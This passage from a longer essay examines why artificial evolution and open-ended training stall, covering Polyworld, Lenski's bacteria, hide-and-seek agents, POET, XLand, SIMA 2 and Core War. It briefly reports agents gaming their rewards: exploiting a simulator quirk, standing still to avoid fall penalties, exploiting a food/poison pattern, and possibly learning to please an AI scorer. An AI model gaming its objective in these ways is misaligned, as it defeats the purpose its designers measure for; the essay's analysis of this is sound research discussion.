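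Alternatively, the task may still reward ability, but too little to offset the resources a better brain uses. Abler creatures then score higher on the task but leave no more offspring. In this case, the stopping point should shift with the demands of the environment. Auerbach and Bongard (2014), in *Environmental Influence on the Evolution of Morphological Complexity in Machines*, found such a shift when they evolved the bodies of simulated machines for locomotion. When they penalised complexity, more complex bodies evolved in complex environments than in a simple one.

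A population can also stop improving because every small change is harmful, even though a very different design would do better. Suppose a creature would find more food if it remembered where food grows. It needs both neurons that store the location and connections that use this memory to steer. Either change alone disturbs its steering without bringing in more food, so selection removes it. Separate populations that start alike may then stop at different levels, and one may improve suddenly after a long flat period.

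Finally, genetic drift may outweigh the remaining advantage, which happens when that advantage is below roughly one divided by the population size. If each useful mutation in the original model adds 0.1 to x, growth fades out near x = 2.8 instead of 3.0 in a population of 1,000, and near 2.0 in a population of 100.

In Lynch's model, apart from the effects of mutation, the time a population spends at a given level of a trait is proportional to its average fitness at that level, raised to the power of twice the effective population size. The effective size determines the strength of drift and is typically far below the number of breeding individuals. If one level gives 0.1% higher fitness than another, a population with an effective size of 100 spends only 1.2 times as long at the fitter level, while one with an effective size of 10,000 spends almost 500 million times as long.

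| Cause of the stall | What to look for | Change that should restart growth |
|---|---|---|
| The payoff has saturated | Scores near the maximum; abler creatures score no higher | A harder or different task |
| The price equals the benefit | Abler creatures score higher but leave no more offspring | Cheaper neurons, or a task that pays more for ability |
| Small changes are all harmful | Nearly all mutants do worse; separate runs stop at different levels, with rare jumps | More or longer runs, larger mutations, or rewards for intermediate steps |
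| Drift outweighs the advantage | Many mutants do about equally well; averages wander; larger populations get further | A larger population |

These causes can act together. A flat graph may also have a more mundane cause, since Lynch points out that selection stops when a population has no genetic variation left for the trait. In a simulation, the genome format may not allow a larger or more elaborate brain. The designer can check this by breeding creatures directly for the trait and seeing how far it changes.

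### Growth that selection did not cause

A rising graph of complexity can mislead too, because complexity can grow even when it gives no advantage. Life began with very simple organisms and could not become much simpler. Random change that is equally likely to make a lineage simpler or more complex will therefore raise average complexity over time. The biologist John Maynard Smith called this the "obvious and uninteresting explanation" for the growth of complexity in the fossil record.

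Miconi (2008), in *Evolution and Complexity*, describes the distinction between driven and passive trends, which the biologist McShea developed for this problem. A trend is driven if the whole process is biased in one direction, for instance because more complex species consistently survive better. It is passive if there is no overall bias and the average or maximum complexity rises only because of something like a limit on how simple a species can be. A passive trend may still involve a lot of selection, as long as selection pushes some lineages towards complexity and others towards simplicity.

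Much of the quarrel over progress in evolution comes from confusing a rise in the complexity of the most complex creatures with a general drive towards complexity. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould accepted the first but denied the second. Miconi quotes a similar point from Darwin, who asked what an earthworm would gain from being highly organised and concluded that, if it gained nothing, natural selection might leave it unchanged for ages.

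The distinction is hard to test with fossils because nobody can rerun the history of life without selection, but a simulation can be rerun that way. Auerbach and Bongard found that their machines' bodies became more complex than chance alone would predict, which is evidence of a driven trend. The Polyworld group also built a version of each run that matched the original in almost everything except selection.

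### Polyworld with selection switched off

*Passive and Driven Trends in the Evolution of Complexity* (Yaeger, Griffith and Sporns, 2011) describes ten pairs of runs that the three researchers first reported in 2008. In the first run of each pair, which was a normal one, creatures lived, mated and died according to their own behaviour, and the researchers recorded every birth and death. The second run started from the same point with selection off. Whenever a creature had been born in the first run, the program bred two random parents, and whenever one had died, it killed a random creature.

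Both runs in a pair therefore had the same population size at every moment and statistically similar numbers of mutations. In the run without selection, creatures still moved and saw their surroundings, but nothing they did affected how many offspring they left. Any consistent difference in brain complexity between the paired runs should then be due to selection.

*How evolution guides complexity* (Yaeger, 2009) describes the world as holding between 90 and 300 creatures, with two food patches at opposite ends, one with 80% of the food and the other with 20%. Brains could have up to 217 neurons. The first creatures had nearly the smallest possible brains and tended to run towards food and away from attackers, but they would have died out without further evolution.

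Each run lasted 30,000 time steps, or about 400 generations. For roughly the first 4,000 steps, neural complexity grew significantly faster with selection than without. Selection drove this rise, as one would expect in a population that had to improve or die out.

Then complexity levelled off in the runs with selection, while it kept drifting upwards in the others. The drifting populations overtook the selected ones at around step 7,000 and stayed ahead, ending at an average of about 0.33, compared with 0.275 under selection. Ten pairs is a small sample, and the researchers used the threshold for a one-sided test, which is lenient for a gap that changed direction.

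The drifting populations also levelled off, but only because mutation had randomised their genomes. By about step 10,000, each bit was roughly as likely to be on as off, so further mutations no longer changed the average. Complexity might have drifted higher if the format had allowed genomes to grow.

In seven of the ten selected populations, complexity stayed near the same modest level until the end. In the other three, it rose again after step 20,000 and reached about the level of the drifting populations. Yaeger and colleagues infer that a new or improved behaviour had appeared and its genes had spread.

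### What stopped the Polyworld populations

Energy use by neurons cannot explain the plateau, because Yaeger had set neurons and connections to use no energy in these experiments. Later runs that selected for complexity itself showed that the brains had not reached the limit of what the genome could encode either.

Selection stalled largely because the creatures were already doing nearly as well as they could. By about step 4,000, most of them lived in the food patches, distributed roughly in proportion to the food in each. This is close to the best arrangement for a population of foragers, and it hardly changed after step 7,000. The creatures needed to do little more than stay near food and often try to eat and mate, so a cleverer brain gave them little advantage.

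But the selected populations stayed below the others in complexity. If nothing more could be gained, selection should have stopped affecting complexity, and they should have drifted up too. The researchers think selection held complexity where it was because most changes to a brain that worked well enough made it worse. The three late rises support this, since they suggest that better designs existed but were hard to reach.

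Drift alone cannot explain a gap between selected and drifting populations either, but it may still have contributed, because in a population of 90 to 300 it outweighs advantages smaller than roughly 0.3% to 1%. A small population also produces few mutations, so a rare combination can take a long time to appear. Running the same world with thousands of creatures would show how much population size mattered.

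It is also unclear whether the seven flat populations had stalled for good. The ten runs produced three rises, or roughly one for every 80,000 steps spent on the plateau. If rises came at random at that rate, 95% of populations would have one within about 240,000 steps, which is eight times the length of the runs. The estimate is crude, especially because all three rises came late, but it shows how easily a population that is still improving slowly can look stalled in a short run.

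### Selecting for complexity itself

If complexity stops rising under natural selection, a designer could reward it directly. The Polyworld group tried this in a few runs. The program kept a list of about 30 of the most complex brains that had ever lived and bred a replacement from this list each time a creature died. Average complexity reached about 0.9, around three times the level in the ordinary runs.

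After about 6,000 steps, however, when complexity was around 0.75, most of the creatures were spinning in small circles and ignoring both food and each other. Spinning constantly changed their view while keeping neighbouring pixels related, which probably raised the complexity of activity throughout their brains. Near the peak their behaviour became more varied, but they still did not look for food.

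The same idea had worked better elsewhere. Yaeger describes an experiment in which Sporns and Lungarella evolved a simulated robotic arm for complexity and found that it grasped a moving block as efficiently as an arm evolved for grasping. The block was the only source of non-random input, so attending to it was the only way to raise complexity, whereas Polyworld had many other interesting things to look at.

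Doing well may nonetheless require high complexity. In *The Minimal Complexity of Adapting Agents Increases with Fitness*, Joshi, Tononi and Koch (2013) evolved the brains of simple creatures that had to cross a maze quickly. They found that, over tens of thousands of generations, the minimum complexity of a brain rose with its fitness. Brains could be more complex than their fitness required, but not much simpler. A brain with complexity to spare can improve without adding more, so a plateau in complexity doesn't prove that behaviour has stopped improving.

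### A ceiling in every successful run

In *Genesis*, Anushka Sharma (2026) tested whether evolution could keep going without a fitness function. The 512 agents in its world survive by meeting physical limits. One is an energy requirement that rises with the 1.5th power of genome length, so doubling the length multiplies the requirement by about 2.8. The program adjusts how strict the limits are to keep about 70% to 90% of agents viable, and brings back archived genomes when novelty runs low.

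Seven of twelve runs were still evolving after 10,000 generations, meaning that a reasonable share of genetic changes persisted. In all seven, complexity levelled off between 140 and 155. Sharma measured complexity by how hard the agents' expressed traits were to compress, so these numbers do not describe brains and cannot be compared with Polyworld's.

Sharma suggests that fixed physical laws may be unable to support open-ended evolution, and plans to let the laws themselves evolve. A simpler possibility is that the penalty for longer genomes had grown to match their benefit. Since this penalty rises faster than length, genome length is likely to reach a limit unless the benefits also accelerate. Lowering the penalty and seeing whether complexity settled at a higher level would help distinguish the two explanations.

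In a follow-up, Sharma let agents change their surroundings by releasing a chemical. She ran ten trials and ten controls, each for 50,000 generations. In the controls, agents were still penalised for the release but no chemical appeared. The agents' behaviour was equally complex in both groups. However, the original measure of complexity was zero throughout, far below the earlier ceiling, so the experiment is a poor test of whether changing the environment can help agents exceed that ceiling. Genesis is another example of a plateau, but a few runs and one short paper are too little evidence for a general law.

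### Bacteria that kept improving

The best evidence that selection need not stall comes from living bacteria. For more than thirty years, Richard Lenski's laboratory has kept twelve populations of *E. coli* in flasks with a small amount of glucose. Every day, the researchers move 1% of each population to fresh medium, which allows about 6.6 generations of growth. Every 500 generations, they freeze samples, which they can later revive to compete against their descendants.

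Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, tested whether fitness was still rising between generations 40,000 and 60,000. They ran more than 1,100 competitions with nine of the populations, measuring fitness by comparing how fast two strains grew in the same flask. Average fitness had risen in all nine, although the researchers had kept the environment as constant as they could.

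They compared two curves fitted to earlier data, where w is fitness relative to the original ancestor and t is the number of generations:

With a ceiling: w = 1 + 0.7007 × t / (t + 4,431)

Without a ceiling: w = (0.00515 × t + 1)^0.095

The curve with a ceiling, which can never exceed about 1.70, predicted a further gain of 1.3% over the 20,000 generations. The curve without a ceiling predicted 3.9%. The actual gain was 5.1%, so the curve without a ceiling was much closer, though slightly too low.

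A curve without a ceiling can still become very flat. On this curve, average fitness would reach twice the ancestor's after about 286,000 generations, or nearly 120 years of daily transfers. Doubling the average fitness at generation 60,000 would take almost 90 million generations. The comparison also doesn't rule out every ceiling, since another curve with a higher limit might fit just as well. Lenski and colleagues conclude that adaptation can continue indefinitely, "or at least for a long time".

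The experiment nonetheless shows that a short run can be misleading. After 400 generations, about as long as the Polyworld runs, the ceiling-free curve puts the bacteria's fitness at only 1.11, roughly 15% of the improvement they had made by generation 60,000. Bacteria and simulated creatures may improve at different rates, but a designer should be slow to declare a stall after a few hundred generations.

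One population does seem to have become partly stuck. It had the lowest fitness and also gained the least, 2.5% over the 20,000 generations, with no significant gain in the second half. This is surprising because fitter populations usually gain less from each useful mutation, so the least fit should have the most room to improve. Lenski and colleagues infer that the population had evolved into a state where fewer useful mutations were available. Pieces of DNA that copy themselves into new places had caused unusually many of its mutations. These may have disrupted genes too severely for later fine-tuning, but this is conjecture.

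The three fittest populations tested had all evolved mutation rates about a hundred times the normal rate. So a shortage of mutations had probably limited the others, even though the flasks held far more individuals than Polyworld.

### Whether rising fitness means rising ability

These bacteria became better competitors, but not cleverer. Kokko (2021), in *The stagnation paradox*, explains that a gain in competition need not make a population grow faster or larger on its own. In an early comparison, the evolved bacteria outnumbered their ancestors when the two shared a flask, but produced fewer cells than the ancestors when each grew alone. The evolved cells were also larger.

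Kokko imagines a world that can hold only two million individuals, with a million ancestors and a million evolved individuals. If the evolved type is 70% fitter, it might grow to 1,259,260 while the ancestors fall to 740,740. When the ancestors eventually disappear, each evolved individual replaces only itself on average, because all its competitors are equally good.

The change in average fitness therefore has two parts. A new type does better than its ancestors in the environment they created, but as it spreads, it makes that environment more competitive. If a rare newcomer leaves 1.7 offspring where its ancestors left 1, but leaves only 1 once everyone is like it, the gain of 0.7 and the loss of 0.7 add up to zero.

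In a full simulated world where creatures reproduce by surviving, the average number of offspring also stays near one whether or not they are improving, so a flat graph of births is no evidence of a stall. The designer needs to save early creatures and later make them compete with their descendants, as Lenski's laboratory did. Lenski and colleagues argue that gains against a distant ancestor reflect better handling of the constant parts of the environment, since tricks that work only against current neighbours should not produce a steady rise.

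The definition of fitness can also create or remove a plateau. Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, compared the laboratory's usual measure, fitness per generation, with fitness per daily growth cycle. In a hypothetical example, fitness per cycle levelled off early while fitness per generation kept rising, because the evolving bacteria produced less growth from the same food. In the real data, both measures showed the same long-term rise, which makes that rise more credible, but the measures ranked the twelve populations differently at almost every time point.

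Even by the usual measure, fitness rose only from 1 to about 1.8. Wiser and Lenski (2015), in *A Comparison of Methods to Measure Fitness in Escherichia coli*, attribute this gain to a benign environment and an ancestor that had probably already adapted to laboratory life. The bacteria's continued small improvements in competing for glucose show that selection can refine an existing ability for a very long time, but not that it will keep producing new abilities.

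One population in the experiment evolved the ability to feed on citrate, a chemical that had been in every flask from the beginning but that neither the ancestor nor the other eleven populations could use. Lenski and colleagues had to exclude this population from the fitness results for generations 40,000 to 60,000 because the new food source made their standard competition test unsuitable. A designer who tracked only the average fitness of the remaining populations would have missed the most important change.

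## Keeping the tasks ahead of the population

In the model of where growth stops, a harder task raised the creatures' final ability, but a task that was far too hard left them with none. A designer who wants ability to keep growing therefore has to raise the difficulty gradually, as the population improves.

Suppose a share p of the population passes a test, and only creatures that pass can reproduce. The test separates two randomly chosen creatures only if one passes and the other fails, which happens with probability

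2 × p × (1 − p)

If half the population passes a test, one member passes and the other fails in 50% of pairs. If 99% pass, or only 1%, this happens in about 2% of pairs, so the test gives selection little basis for favoring one individual over another. A fixed test that suits a population at first will therefore lose its effect as the population improves.

Researchers have looked for ways to create harder tests automatically, so that designers don't have to keep writing them by hand. They have made populations compete, written programs that generate environments and discard unsuitable ones, and used trained models to produce new worlds on request.

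### Arms races

In competitive coevolution, each side gains at the other's expense, so every improvement makes the opponents' task harder. According to *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing* (2015), researchers presume that this arms race helps populations avoid getting stuck, because the fitness of each strategy keeps changing.

A well-known example used reinforcement learning instead of evolution. In reinforcement learning, a program adjusts a network's weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, describe how agents at OpenAI learned by playing hide-and-seek against each other. Teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers shared an area with boxes and ramps, which they could move and lock in place. Hiders gained a point for every moment when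 no seeker could see any of them and lost one otherwise, and seekers got the opposite. The seekers had to stand still for the first 40% of each game. Nobody rewarded the agents for using the objects, but their strategies went through six stages:

1. Seekers chased hiders, and hiders ran away.
2. After about 25 million games, hiders built shelters by pushing boxes together and locking them.
3. After another 75 million, seekers used ramps to jump into the shelters.
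4. Some 10 million games later, hiders locked the ramps at the edge of the area before building.
5. After 380 million games in total, seekers climbed a locked ramp onto a box and rode the box to the shelter.
6. Hiders locked all the boxes first.

The researchers had expected the fourth stage to be the last. Riding boxes was possible only because of a quirk in how the simulator handled movement. The standard version took 34 hours of training to reach the fourth stage, and fewer stages appeared when the starting layouts varied less.

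Baker and colleagues then tested whether the skills carried over to five new tasks in the same kind of world. On three of them, the hide-and-seek agents learned faster and ended with higher scores than untrained networks or networks trained to explore. But they were slightly slower than untrained networks at learning to build a shelter around an object, even though they had built shelters in millions of games. The researchers suspect that the agents' skills were too entangled with the original game to be easily reused.

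### Courses that are neither too easy nor too hard

In hide-and-seek, the opponents kept changing, but the rules and the kinds of objects stayed the same. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, argue that competition on a fixed task, such as winning at Go, will never produce a general AI that can write poetry and invent mathematics. Their POET algorithm therefore changes the environments too.

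They tested it with a simulated two-legged walker that had to cross courses with gaps, stumps, stairs and rough ground. The walker gained points for moving forward and lost 100 if it fell. It solved a course by reaching the end with at least 230 points. POET began with a flat course and an untrained walker, then repeated these steps:

1. It created new courses by randomly changing existing ones on which the walker already scored at least 200.
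2. It kept a new course only if a walker scored between 50 and 300 on it, and favoured courses unlike earlier ones. It kept up to 20 courses at a time and removed the oldest to make room.
3. It trained each walker on its own course.
4. It regularly tried the walkers on each other's courses. If a visiting walker did better than the resident, it took over the course.

To train a walker, POET made 512 randomly altered copies of the walker's network, scored them all, and moved the original weights towards the alterations that had scored well. This method, called evolution strategies, relies on random variation and scoring, as selection does, but it combines the results into a single update of the weights, much like gradient training.

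Exchanging walkers between courses could keep POET from getting stuck at a good-enough solution. One walker, for example, had learned to shuffle along flat ground in a crouch. POET made a harder copy of its course by adding small stumps, where the walker kept stumbling until it learned to stand up and jump. The standing walker then replaced the crouching one on the flat course, and further training there raised its score to 349. A crouching walker that had the same amount of training but no replacement reached only 309.

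Each of three POET runs took about ten days on 256 processor cores. Wang and colleagues picked some of the difficult courses that POET had created and solved, and trained new walkers directly on them. On three of these courses, the best of five attempts scored 18, 40 and 14. The walkers had learned to stop in front of obstacles, because standing still avoided the penalty for falling.

The researchers also tried training walkers for a difficult course on a direct series of increasingly hard ones, using as much computation as POET had. This often worked for the easiest of the target courses, but not for the harder ones. When POET could not move walkers between courses, it solved none of the courses in the hardest category. Shulman and Bostrom's smooth series of increasingly hard tests could have the same problem, because a series that leads straight to the goal may leave out a detour that the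 population needs.

POET could not generate endless new challenges in this experiment because a few numbers with fixed upper limits defined each course, and the walker had the same task on every course. *Enhanced POET* (2020), a follow-up, concedes that the original still had difficulty balancing creativity and optimisation. The follow-up aimed for an algorithm that could keep inventing and solving new kinds of challenge.

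### Changing the goals as well

DeepMind's XLand varied both the agents' goals and the worlds they acted in. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, define an XLand task as a combination of a three-dimensional world, a goal for each player and the behaviour of the other players. They built goals from simple relations, such as being near, seeing or holding something. In hide-and-seek, for example, one player has the goal of seeing the other, who tries not to be seen. More complicated goals combine several relations, such as holding a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one.

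The agents learned by reinforcement learning, and a program changed their tasks as they improved. Each generation of agents learned partly by imitating the one before and also supplied new opponents and partners. Reinforcement learning on a fixed mix of tasks did not produce a generally capable agent, and Stooke and colleagues found that adapting the tasks to the agents was particularly important.

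After training on about 700,000 games, the final agent earned some reward in every test task that a human could solve, including Capture the Flag, which it had never played. This is a modest standard, because an agent earns reward whenever its goal is met, even for a moment. The final agent's most general skill was to keep trying things until it recognised that it had reached its goal. In 2023, DeepMind followed it with AdA, an agent trained by reinforcement learning in a larger version of XLand. Over a few attempts, AdA adapted to unfamiliar tasks about as quickly as people did.

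### Worlds made to order

Programmers had to build XLand's objects and physics. A world model, which is a neural network that predicts what an agent will see after each action, could do much of this work instead. For example, Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can generate a scene from a written description and let an agent move around in it.

The SIMA Team (2025), in *SIMA 2*, combined Genie 3 with SIMA 2, an agent built on Google's Gemini model. SIMA 2 watches a screen and controls a keyboard and mouse. To let it improve without human demonstrations, the team had one Gemini model set tasks that SIMA 2 could probably manage. A second scored each attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. SIMA 2 then trained on its own scored attempts. The first model could also identify SIMA 2's weaker skills and assign more practice on them.

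The team first tried this in ASKA, a Viking survival game that SIMA 2 had not trained on. Given a fixed list of tasks, SIMA 2 succeeded at fewer than a quarter at first and eventually at all of them. Its average score also passed that of experienced human players. When Gemini also set the tasks, SIMA 2 learned enough to build a shelter within an hour, with people giving it instructions during the test. The earlier version did not get nearly as far.

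SIMA 2 practised in city scenes generated by Genie 3, mostly by finding things, such as a lollipop in a sweet shop. Its scores improved on nearly all the practice tasks, often by 25 points or more. They also improved on most of the test tasks, which were set in natural scenes it had not practised in.

The SIMA Team call this a preliminary first example of an agent learning inside such a general world model. Because Gemini did the scoring, SIMA 2 may partly have learned to do what Gemini scores highly. The team had adjusted the scoring instructions to match human preferences, but only on a small set of attempts. The shelter in ASKA is stronger evidence, since building it did not depend on Gemini's scores. The Genie 3 experiment used a fixed set of worlds and tasks, so it did not test whether Genie 3 can keep supplying harder worlds as an agent improves.

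### Why the lesson may carry over to evolution

Of these systems, POET relied most on evolutionary methods. It changed its courses by mutation and selection and trained its walkers with evolution strategies. XLand's agents used reinforcement learning, but their training program also copied the more successful agents and mutated the settings that determined their tasks. The hide-and-seek agents used reinforcement learning alone. SIMA 2 learned from human play, reinforcement learning and its own scored attempts.

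Their lesson about difficulty should still apply to evolution, because both kinds of method depend on differences in reward. If every small change to a network earns the same reward, the rewards don't indicate which way to change the weights in reinforcement learning or which mutants to select in evolution. Wang and colleagues expect that reinforcement learning could replace evolution strategies in POET without changing the rest of the algorithm.

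The amount of experience needed is less likely to carry over to evolution. Reinforcement learning could use each batch of games to adjust all 1.6 million weights of the hide-and-seek network, while mutation and selection have to find useful combinations by chance. The hide-and-seek agents also faced no penalty for having more neurons and did not have to survive long enough to breed. Their results are evidence about how to choose tasks, but not about the other conditions that make intelligence worthwhile.

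### Programs that can beat only one opponent

Core War, a game from 1984, is a direct way to test evolution through competition. Programs called warriors share the memory of a virtual computer, and each tries to make the others crash. Unlike the creatures in Tierra, warriors have no protected memory, so they can overwrite each other's instructions.

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) evolved warriors by having a language model rewrite them, instead of mutating them randomly, and keeping the versions that fought well. To preserve variety, they made each new warrior compete for a place only against others that behaved similarly.

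The researchers first evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 warriors written by people. Of the human-written warriors, 96.3% lost to or tied with at least one evolved warrior, but a single evolved warrior could beat or tie only 27.9% of them on average. Most evolved warriors had learned to handle their training opponent but not to fight well in general.

The researchers then ran several rounds of competition, in each of which they evolved a new warrior to fight all the earlier champions at once. They did this from 96 different starting warriors and tested the champions against 317 human-written warriors that had not been training opponents. On average, later champions beat or tied more of these warriors, and one of the best beat or tied about 85%. Champions from separate runs also came to behave more alike, although their code remained just as different.

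But the champions' behaviour changed less and less from round to round, partly because of the method. In the second round, one of the two opponents is new, but in the tenth, only one of ten is. Each new champion therefore changes the task less than the one before, and the arms race weakens even if the warriors could still improve a lot.

### Rivals that go round in circles

Biologists use the term Red Queen dynamics for competition in which species must keep adapting just to hold their position. The name comes from a character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. Populations can keep changing in this way without getting better.

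An invented example is a population that plays rock-paper-scissors. Each creature always makes the same move, and a tie counts as half a win. Suppose most creatures play rock at first. Paper does best against them and becomes common, then scissors, then rock again:

| Stage | Share playing rock | Share playing paper | Share playing scissors | Rock's win rate | Paper's win rate | Scissors' win rate |
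|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 20% | 20% | 50% | 70% | 30% |
| 2 | 20% | 60% | 20% | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| 3 | 20% | 20% | 60% | 70% | 30% | 50% |

After the third stage, the population returns to the first. A creature that plays rock wins 50%, then 30%, then 70% of its games without changing.

Comparing each population only with the one just before it would be misleading. The second-, third- and fourth-stage populations would each win 58% of games against their immediate predecessor, which looks like steady progress, but the third would win only 42% against the first. Contests with saved ancestors are therefore reliable only if the ancestors come from many different stages.

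Training against many earlier opponents can also reduce the cycling. In rock-paper-scissors, every move does equally well against an equal mix of all three, so switching moves brings no advantage. In Core War, Kumar and colleagues counted sets of three champions in which the first beat the second, the second beat the third and the third beat the first. They found 77% fewer when new warriors trained against up to ten earlier champions instead of only the latest.

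*Novelty Search in Competitive Coevolution* (2014) explains that coevolving populations easily fall into a "mediocre stable state", in which they keep reusing the same few solutions. This can look like real competition although neither side improves.

Some researchers see constant change as an advantage. *Co-Evolving Complexity* (2025) describes an attacker and a team of defenders that adapt to each other. When the attacker tries to flank them, the defenders learn to spread out. The attacker then switches to a tandem strategy, and the defenders learn to focus. The paper argues that this stops the agents from settling on a single brittle strategy. It also reports that when one side stopped adapting, the other soon stalled. However, the defenders' survival times would rise and fall even if the two sides were only repeating a cycle, so that pattern alone would not show that either side was improving.

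Rewards can also mislead in the opposite direction. In hide-and-seek, the hiders' reward kept falling even after they had learned to lock all the boxes, probably because small teams often ran out of time before finishing.

### When one side wins too easily

An arms race can also end when one side becomes far better than the other. If every predator catches every prey animal it meets, being slightly faster doesn't help either the predators or the prey. Both sides then change only by drift. Researchers call this disengagement or detachment.

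*Substitution of the Fittest* (2021) describes a simulation in which a population of hosts competes with a population of parasites. Each individual's ability is the number of ones in its genome, up to 100. When neither side had a built-in advantage, they kept each other under pressure and both reached 100. When the settings favoured the parasites, both had reached only about 50 by generation 150. The two populations then stopped putting pressure on each other, and chance alone would never have brought them back into competition.

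According to *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025), this commonly happens when differences in fitness become too small to guide selection, or when one population evolves faster than the other. The sign is that one side wins nearly every contest and scores hardly vary within either side. Average traits may then start to drift, and more contests of the same kind will not help.

A designer can let the two sides evolve in turns, so that neither gets too far ahead. *Novelty Search in Competitive Coevolution* describes another method, which rewards individuals whose opponents' scores vary widely. An individual that beats everyone would earn no such reward. POET avoids the problem by rejecting courses on which walkers score below 50 or above 300, but this works only because courses do not have to win to stay in the population.

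### New behaviour without greater ability

If competition fails, a designer might reward creatures for doing something new. New behaviour can be a stepping stone, but creatures can also differ in endless trivial ways. *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence* (Momennejad and Raileanu, 2026) mentions the "noisy TV" problem, in which a system confuses noise with novelty. A television showing static always has a new picture, but a creature can't learn anything useful from it. The paper cites a proposal that an open-ended system should look for things that are learnable as well as new.

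Baker and colleagues found a similar problem when they rewarded agents for reaching situations they had rarely been in. If the program counted only the boxes' positions, the agents moved the boxes a lot. If it also counted the boxes' rotation and speed, or everything the agents could observe, they moved the boxes much less, presumably because they could reach new situations without doing anything interesting, much like Polyworld's spinning creatures.

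A growing collection of behaviours is therefore not evidence of growing ability, so the designer should also check whether creatures improve at tasks not used in selection. POET's score limits offer some protection, because a strange new course enters the population only if a walker can make some progress on it but has not mastered it.

### Whether any set-up supplies unlimited pressure

Open-ended evolution has long been a research aim in artificial life and is now one in machine learning too. Wang and colleagues ask whether an algorithm could produce results worth waiting a billion years for. Momennejad and Raileanu note that some researchers think superhuman intelligence requires an open-ended process. If a set-up already supplied unlimited pressure towards general intelligence, a designer would only need to run it for longer on faster computers.

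None of these experiments supports that claim. Baker and colleagues call the range of strategies in hide-and-seek "inherently bounded" and doubt that agents would get past the sixth stage without changes to the game. POET's courses have fixed limits. XLand has far more tasks, but its goals still combine a small set of relations between players, objects and floors. Momennejad and Raileanu criticise POET and XLand for varying tasks within one family of environments without testing whether abilities transfer to fundamentally different ones. They propose a theoretical framework for training systems to learn basic operations that can be recombined in new worlds, but they don't demonstrate it.

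Even an unlimited supply of tasks would not create pressure towards general intelligence unless the tasks kept requiring new abilities. A designer could set addition problems with ever larger numbers, but once a creature had learned to add and carry digits, larger numbers would need only more time and memory. Core War has a related limitation. Its virtual computer can in principle run any program, including an intelligent one, but fights between warriors may never reward intelligence.

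Genie 3 comes closer, because it can generate many kinds of scenes that nobody programmed. But someone or something still has to choose useful tasks in those scenes and recognise success. Gemini scored SIMA 2's attempts, so progress could stop at tasks Gemini can't judge. Gemini may be able to judge tasks much harder than those it can do itself, since recognising a good solution is often easier than finding one. SIMA 2 also has a short memory and struggles with long tasks that take many steps of reasoning, so harder worlds alone might not make it more capable.

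Better evidence for unlimited pressure would be a long run in which agents kept improving at several kinds of tasks they had never trained on. The tests in XLand and Genie 3 used unfamiliar tasks, but these were still variations on finding, moving or holding things in three-dimensional space.

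## Checking what has evolved

When a population keeps improving and its best creatures do well in their world, they may have learned to remember and plan in ways that carry over to new situations. They may instead have memorised that one world, or be following a simple reflex or exploiting a mistake in the simulator. The designer cannot distinguish these cases by fitness alone and has to run separate tests. Even creatures that pass may not have the goals the designer hoped for.

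### Tests that a reflex cannot pass

The most direct test is to move creatures to a world that none of their ancestors encountered. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) recounts an experiment in which digital organisms gained fitness by following a trail of nutrients and lost some by stepping off it. They couldn't sense where the trail ended, so the researchers expected even the best to take one step too many. One organism got a perfect score by counting its steps and stopping at the end. Counting is a form of memory, but this organism would presumably have stopped too early on a longer trail.

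Removing a creature's senses shows whether it needs them. *Emergence of Novelty in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2022) reports that agents without sensory input still evolved to get through mazes by memorising a sequence of moves, but failed completely when they started from a slightly different place. Reaching the end of a familiar maze is therefore poor evidence that an agent uses its senses to navigate.

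A designer can also erase a creature's memory halfway through a task. If the creature does just as well afterwards, it is probably a reactive agent, which *Optimal Selective Attention in Reactive Agents* (2015) defines as one that bases its actions only on its most recent observation. According to the paper, evolved agents are unlikely to be more complex than they need to be to perform well. A designer can therefore expect reflexes in tasks that require nothing more.

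To rule out reflexes, a test must include situations that look the same but require different actions because of what happened earlier. Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012), in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, evolved agents that had to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. Each agent had four upward-looking sensors with a gap in the middle, so most sensor patterns could come from a block of either size. The blocks also fell diagonally, and an agent could tell their direction only by comparing sensor readings from different moments.

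Marstaller and colleagues then measured how much an agent's brain represented, meaning the information it held about the world beyond what its sensors showed at that moment. An equivalent form of their measure is

R = H(E | S) − H(E | S, M)

H is uncertainty in bits, E is the state of the world, S is what the sensors show and M is the state of the brain. Suppose food is equally likely to be on the left or right, and a light briefly shows which. Once the light goes out, the sensors leave one bit of uncertainty about where the food is. A neuron that always remembers the side gives R = 1, one that is right 90% of the time gives about 0.53, and one that only copies the dark sensor gives 0.

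R rose as the agents adapted, so selection had favoured brains that kept track of the world. But a high R does not establish intelligence. A blind maze-runner that counts its moves also holds information about its position that it cannot sense, but its skill is useless in any other maze.

A task that seems to need memory may have an easier solution. *Sooner than Expected* (2016) describes a robot that must move up a gradient to the top, then back down. It should need one bit of memory to know which way it is going. But because the arena never changes size, the robot could read its sensors once at the start and follow one of two fixed routes. Varying the size of the arena should rule this out.

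Simple hand-written programs can reveal such shortcuts before a long run begins. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which networks had to learn during their lives to tell food from poison. The researchers changed which objects were food every generation, so inborn preferences were useless. High-scoring networks still evolved, but they had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensory input. Food and poison had always alternated, so a network could succeed by reversing its response each time. A one-line program that ate every second object would have exposed the flaw, which the researchers fixed by randomising the order.

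Hand-written programs can also help a designer recognise good solutions that look clumsy. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved two-wheeled robots to drive towards a light, and expected them to steer smoothly, like a well-known hand-written design. Many robots instead spun towards the light, which looked inefficient. However, spinning worked at higher motor speeds, was less affected by differences between robots and was less likely to leave them stuck in corners.

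### Does the creature plan its way back to water?

Suppose a designer gives creatures like Bejjani and colleagues' both a compass and a memory, which the originals lacked, and they evolve on a beach with the sea to the west. They walk inland to feed and return when they need water. There are at least three possible explanations:

1. **Compass rule:** when short of water, the creature walks west.
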